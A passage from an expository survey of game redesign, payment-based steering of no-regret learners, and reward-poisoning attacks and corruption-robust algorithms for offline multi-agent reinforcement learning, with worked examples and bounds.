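A regulator or platform can use the same mathematics to improve an outcome. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) considers a designer who knows the original game and can change the payoffs before each round. The players can use any no-regret algorithms and see only their own payoffs. The designer wants them to play a chosen combination of actions in nearly every round, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

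Their method leaves the payoffs of the target combination unchanged and alters the others until each player's target action is better than its alternatives, whatever the others do. For two players, the redesigned game works as follows:

- if both follow the target, each receives the original payoff for that combination;
- if only one follows it, that player receives ρ/2 more than this and the other ρ/2 less;
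- if neither follows it, each again receives the target payoff.

Here ρ is a positive amount small enough to keep all payoffs within the game's original range. Playing the target action always earns a player ρ/2 more than deviating, so a player with regret R deviates at most 2R/ρ times. With ρ = 0.5 and a regret of 1,000 each, the two players together miss the target in at most 8,000 of a million rounds, and they receive altered payoffs only in those rounds. If a target payoff lies at the edge of the permitted range, the designer can use an incentive that fades slowly enough to outweigh the players' regret.

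In measuring how much a designer changes the game, Ma and colleagues count only changes to the payoffs for the combination of actions played, though they mention that every proposed change might also count. Under the second rule, the fixed redesign above would add a constant amount to the total in every round, as in the reconciliation with regret bounds.

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if someone volunteers, but each player would rather leave it to others. A benevolent designer can use taxes and subsidies to make everyone volunteer. The same method lets a malicious designer force an outcome that benefits only itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, it can make the players' average strategies converge to its target, so that they mistake the target for a Nash equilibrium.

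Restricting the attacker to plausible rewards can limit this power in richer settings. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning (2023)* studies Markov games, in which the players' actions also change the state of the environment. If the altered average rewards must stay within the original range, then for some games and targets, falsifying rewards alone cannot succeed at sublinear attack cost.

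### Steering with real payments

A mediator who may pay players but not tax or deceive them has fewer options. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study how this mediator can lead them from a poor equilibrium to a better one. In a stag hunt, for instance, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Learners that start cautiously may settle on hares. The mediator pays a small bonus for hunting stag and compensates anyone who hunts stag when their partner doesn't. Once both hunt stag, no compensation is due, and the bonus can be made smaller the longer the game lasts.

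No fixed total budget is enough to steer no-regret players in games of every length. Players who ignore all payments and stay at the old equilibrium forgo at most the mediator's budget, and they can lose any fixed amount and still satisfy a no-regret guarantee. A budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, can be enough. For games played in a single step, Zhang and colleagues achieve an average payment and a distance from the target that both shrink as T^(−1/4). In games with several moves, where the mediator sees only the moves actually made, steering may require payments in a single round that grow with T, and the rate they achieve slows to T^(−1/8).

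The mediator can reach only existing equilibria this way, because at any other outcome some player would gain by switching, and the mediator would have to match that gain every round. Holding firm 1 at 7.27 units in the Cournot example would cost at least 1.25 a round, or 1.25 million over a million rounds. The attack of Yao and colleagues avoids this cost by making the better alternatives look worse. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players (2025)*, which combines payments with selective disclosure of information, also finds games in which vanishing payments cannot hold players at the mediator's target.

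A permanent expense may still be worthwhile. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the mediator pay as much as the better outcome is worth to it, without assuming that it knows the players' payoffs. To learn a single player's preferences, the mediator repeatedly lowers the payment for whatever the player has just chosen, relative to the other options, so that the average payments come to offset those preferences. If the player values A at 0.3 more than B, the average payment for B ends up about 0.3 higher than for A. With several players, the mediator also sends private signals, which let it study one player while the others' behavior stays fixed. It can then steer the group so that the mediator's average benefit, after payments, approaches the best achievable value, with a shortfall of order T^(−1/4).

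This method may partly explain how an attacker could learn its victim's payoffs, but the learning phase is expensive. The payments average 1 per option, while the player's payoffs range from 0 to 1, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds spent learning.

Yao and colleagues suggest that a well-meaning planner could also improve an outcome by giving incentives to a single player. In the Cournot game, cutting firm 1's output to 7.27 units raises the firms' combined profit by 6.7, but firm 1 loses 7.1 and customers pay more. A planner using real payments would have to compensate firm 1 to get its consent, whereas with false reports firm 1 would bear the loss without knowing the cause.

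## Learning a game from records that include false ones

In the games discussed so far, a learner could check an action's reward by trying it again. In offline learning, agents compute their strategies from a fixed set of past records and cannot gather new ones to check them. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives medical diagnosis and autonomous driving as examples, because past data are plentiful there and letting an untrained program experiment could kill people. Offline learning converges if the computed strategies approach an equilibrium as the number of records grows.

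### Markov games and coverage

The usual model is a Markov game with H steps. At each step the players see the current state, such as the positions of cars at a junction, and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine each player's average reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies a player's action probabilities in every state at every step. The Nash gap here, as in the papers discussed below, is the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own policy, not the largest single gain.

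How much the agents can learn depends on coverage, meaning which states and actions the records include. A single learner needs records of the best policy, but not of every alternative. It can be pessimistic and score each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the records. Unrecorded policies then score low, so the learner chooses the best policy, which is well recorded.

Records of equilibrium play alone are not enough to learn a game's equilibrium. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows this with two one-step games in which the column player pays the row player the amount in the cell their choices select.

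| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is Top and Left in Game 1, and Bottom and Right in Game 2. If the records include every combination except Bottom and Left, they fit both games equally well. Then any pair of strategies, randomised or not, has a Nash gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games, however many uncorrupted records there are.

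To recognise an equilibrium, the learner must know what each player would get by leaving it. Unilateral coverage means that the records include the equilibrium and every combination of actions in which exactly one player departs from it. Uniform coverage means that they include every combination. With ten players, ten actions each and an equilibrium without randomisation, unilateral coverage requires 91 combinations per state and uniform coverage requires ten billion. Cui and Du prove that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough to find an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Their algorithm requires only unilateral coverage. It makes a pessimistic estimate for each player separately, and its Nash gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records.

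### Faking an equilibrium

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, study an attacker who alters recorded rewards so that two learners adopt an equilibrium that the true game does not have. The attacker's target must be the only equilibrium of the game that the learners reconstruct, since otherwise they might choose another. In a one-step zero-sum game, a target without randomisation is the only equilibrium exactly when its payoff to the row player is:

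- strictly higher than every other payoff in its column, so the row player would lose by switching;
- strictly lower than every other payoff in its row, so the column player would lose by switching.

In a Markov game, the same condition must hold in every state at every step, with the expected value of the remaining steps added to each payoff.

The cheapest attack minimises the total change to the rewards,

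Σₖ |r′ₖ − rₖ|

where rₖ is the genuine reward in record k and r′ₖ the altered one. The altered averages must satisfy the two conditions above with some small margin ι. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. Cautious learners may consider any payoff within ρ of the recorded average, in which case the attacker needs a margin of ι + 2ρ.

Matching pennies shows how the attack works. In Wu and colleagues' version, the row player receives a random amount between 0 and 1 when the coins match and loses such an amount when they differ. The average payoffs are:

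| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tails | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker wants both players always to show heads. The first condition already holds, because the row player would do worse by switching to tails. The second fails, because the column player would gain 1 by switching. The attacker must remove that gain and add the margin, say 0.01. It can lower the recorded average for two heads to 0 and raise the average for heads against tails to 0.01. With 100 records per cell, the changes add up to 101. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with 100 records, the changes totaled 99.47 on average for the optimal attack and 250.46 for a simpler attack that also worked.

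The learners then settle on heads. The column player loses 0.5 a round and could raise its payoff by 1 a round by switching to tails, so the Nash gap in the true game is 1. But in the altered records, switching appears to lower its payoff by 0.01.

The attacker can also concentrate its changes on a few records by replacing genuine rewards with the most extreme values allowed. If the four cells have equally many records, it must falsify about 14% of the data. If heads against tails makes up 1% of the data, falsifying about 0.6% of all records is enough. A low overall share of false records therefore gives little protection if they fall on a rarely recorded combination.

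Unilateral coverage does not prevent the attack either. Wu and colleagues prove that the attack is possible if the records include the target and every unilateral departure from it, and if the learners' uncertainty ρ is small enough. In rock paper scissors, for example, five records cover rock against rock and all unilateral departures from it. Altering the two records in which paper beats rock makes both players always playing rock the only equilibrium. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, describes an attack that makes each target action best whatever the other players do. This requires records of every combination of actions, and in some games the amount the attacker must alter grows exponentially with the number of players.

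An equilibrium in which players randomise is harder to fake because its probabilities shift with any small change in the payoffs. Learners that allow for uncertainty therefore can't all be led to exactly the same mixture. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) shows that if players instead receive an exact payoff table, the designer of a one-step zero-sum game can make any pair of mixed strategies the only equilibrium, provided both strategies use the same number of actions. A malicious designer might prefer a mixed equilibrium, because players may become suspicious if a game no longer requires them to randomise.

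### Why more records do not remove the error

The attacker's ability to concentrate on a rare combination of state and action also leads to a general lower bound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues study a single learner in problems where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. If the combinations of state and action have no features in common, d is the number of combinations. They prove that when an adversary may falsify a fraction ε of the records, no algorithm can guarantee an error below order dHε.

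Suppose a learner must choose once among 100 options, using a million records. However the records are distributed, at least one option has no more than 10,000. With ε = 0.1%, the adversary can falsify 1,000 records, at least a tenth of that option's total. Suppose this option has 10,000 records and a recorded success rate of 55%, while the best alternative succeeds 50% of the time. The records may be accurate, or the adversary may have turned 1,000 failures into successes, in which case the true rate is 45%. The learner cannot tell which is the case, so whichever option it picks may have a true success rate 5 percentage points lower than the other's.

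Ten million records would not help, because the adversary could then falsify 10,000 of the option's 100,000 records, and both explanations would still fit. The error floor for estimating averages has the same cause, but it does not grow with the dimension when the data are normally distributed. In that problem all the data concern a single distribution, whereas here the learner must estimate each option's average from a small part of the data. The adversary can therefore raise the false share for one option from ε to dε, and can falsify all of that option's records once d reaches 1/ε.

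A fixed total amount of corruption has less effect as the number of records grows. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures corruption by its total size ζ and proves a lower bound of order dζ/n for n records.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, extend the lower bound of order dHε to two-player games. With uniform coverage, their algorithm has an error of order H²dε plus a term that vanishes as the records accumulate, so it matches the lower bound except for one factor of H. When the only coverage is a form of unilateral coverage in the original data, before falsification, the error rises to order H²d^(3/2)√ε. If, in addition, no combination of state and actions has features close to zero, the bound becomes linear in ε again, but of order H²d³ε. This improves on the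 √ε bound only if ε is below about 1/d³, or 0.1% for ten features.

Without uniform coverage, the learner must also know ε. Suppose 1,000 of a million records concern option A and all show success, while option B succeeds half the time. If all the records are true, A always succeeds. If 0.1% are false, those could be all 1,000 records of A, and A may always fail. An algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best option in uncorrupted data must choose A, so it loses an average of 0.5 per round relative to B if A's records were false. An online learner could check by trying A a few times.

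### Learning from several agents' preferences

Sometimes the records contain no rewards, only judgements about which of two outcomes is better. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study games with n agents in which each record contains two trajectories, τ and τ′, and a label for each agent. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and the label shows which one that agent prefers. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of preferring τ as

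1 / (1 + exp(R(τ′) − R(τ)))

where R is the agent's total reward along a trajectory. If τ is better by 1, the agent prefers it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 2, 88% of the time. An attacker may replace a fraction ε of the records, including the trajectories themselves.

With uniform coverage, Nika and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the records into two halves.
2. From the first half, it estimates each agent's rewards by logistic regression, leaving out the comparisons that fit worst.
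3. It calculates the highest and lowest reward for every state and combination of actions that the margin of error allows.
4. From the second half, it works backwards from the last step with a robust form of regression. For every joint policy, it makes a low estimate of what each agent earns by following the policy and a high estimate of what that agent could earn by departing from it.
5. It subtracts the low estimate from the high one for each agent, adds up the differences, and picks the policy with the smallest total.

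With high probability, this total is at least the true Nash gap, so a policy with a small total is close to equilibrium. Ignoring other factors, the Nash gap with m records is at most of order n(ε + 1/√m). As m grows, this bound shrinks only to order nε.

The omitted factors can be very large. The factor multiplying ε includes e^H, which is about 22,000 for a game of ten steps. The e^H term probably arises because an agent almost always prefers the much better of two trajectories, so the labels contain little information about how much better it is. Rare clicks cause a similar difficulty in bandits with a logistic reward curve.

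With unilateral coverage, step 3 no longer works, because very different rewards may fit the recorded comparisons equally well. The algorithm instead keeps every reward estimate under which the recorded labels are nearly as likely as under the best fit. Within this set, it searches for the rewards under which players would gain the most by leaving the equilibrium, so that the final policy is safe in the worst case.

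An efficient search follows the change in the rewards that increases this gain fastest, but that change depends on the unknown equilibrium. Nika and colleagues instead use the difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the trajectories. They estimate these averages with a robust method that limits the influence of false records. This substitute is biased, and it would be zero if the two policies were the same, leaving the search without a direction. The algorithm also widens its estimates of future rewards where the records are sparse.

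The Nash gap is then at most of order n(√ε + 1/√m), plus a term that shrinks as the search continues. If one record in 10,000 is false, ε is 0.0001 but √ε is 0.01, which is 100 times as large. The single-agent version of the problem has the same rate. Nika and colleagues leave open whether the √ε term is unavoidable, since the known lower bounds are only proportional to ε.

### Settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium

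Both algorithms must examine every joint policy, which is infeasible even in small games. A game with two agents, two actions each, ten states and five steps has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) joint policies, without counting randomised ones. Nika and colleagues therefore give a third algorithm that looks only for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deciding to ignore the mediator before hearing its instruction.

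This algorithm estimates the rewards as before and again works backwards from the last step. It treats each state at each step as a separate one-step game with estimated payoffs, and simulates players who use an optimistic version of exponential weights. After T₂ simulated rounds, their average joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium of that one-step game. The simulation adds a term of order Hn²/T₂ to the bound on the final gap, which is otherwise the same as with unilateral coverage.

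The running time is still large because it includes a term of order (nd)^log(1/ε). With nd = 100 and natural logarithms, this term is about 1.6 billion for ε = 1%, and 40,000 times more for ε = 0.1%. The guarantee is also weaker than one for a Nash equilibrium, except in two-player zero-sum games, where the players' average strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

### How close the bounds are to practice

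Nika and colleagues leave implementing and testing their 2026 algorithms to future work, so these bounds are proved but have not been tested on real preference data. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on the same problem without false records, using simulated environments that included the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Adding trivial trajectories to expert demonstrations substantially improved the learned policies, and unilateral departures in the data also helped, as the theory of coverage predicts. The algorithm in their proof is too slow to run, so they tested a simpler method based on neural networks.

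The bounds of Nika and colleagues may guarantee nothing at the shares of false records that occur in practice. In a game with ten steps (H) and 100 features (d), an agent in their model can gain at most 200 by changing its policy. Under unilateral coverage, their bound on the Nash gap per agent is of order H^(5/2)d^(3/4)√ε, where ε is the share of false records. This is 10,000√ε, ignoring constants and the quality of the coverage, so it falls below 200 only if ε is less than 0.04%. In the studies that Niss and Tewari cite, the share of low-quality participants was at least 2%.

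The proofs can also require unrealistic amounts of data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) proves a result for a single agent that requires on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ comparisons. With H = 10 steps, d = 10 features and ε = 1%, that is about three trillion comparisons.

Real preferences may also violate the Bradley–Terry model without any attack. For example, if people judge a trajectory mainly by how it ends, their answers do not depend on its total reward as the model assumes. Such departures could affect every comparison, whereas the proofs assume that at most a fraction ε of the records depart from the model.
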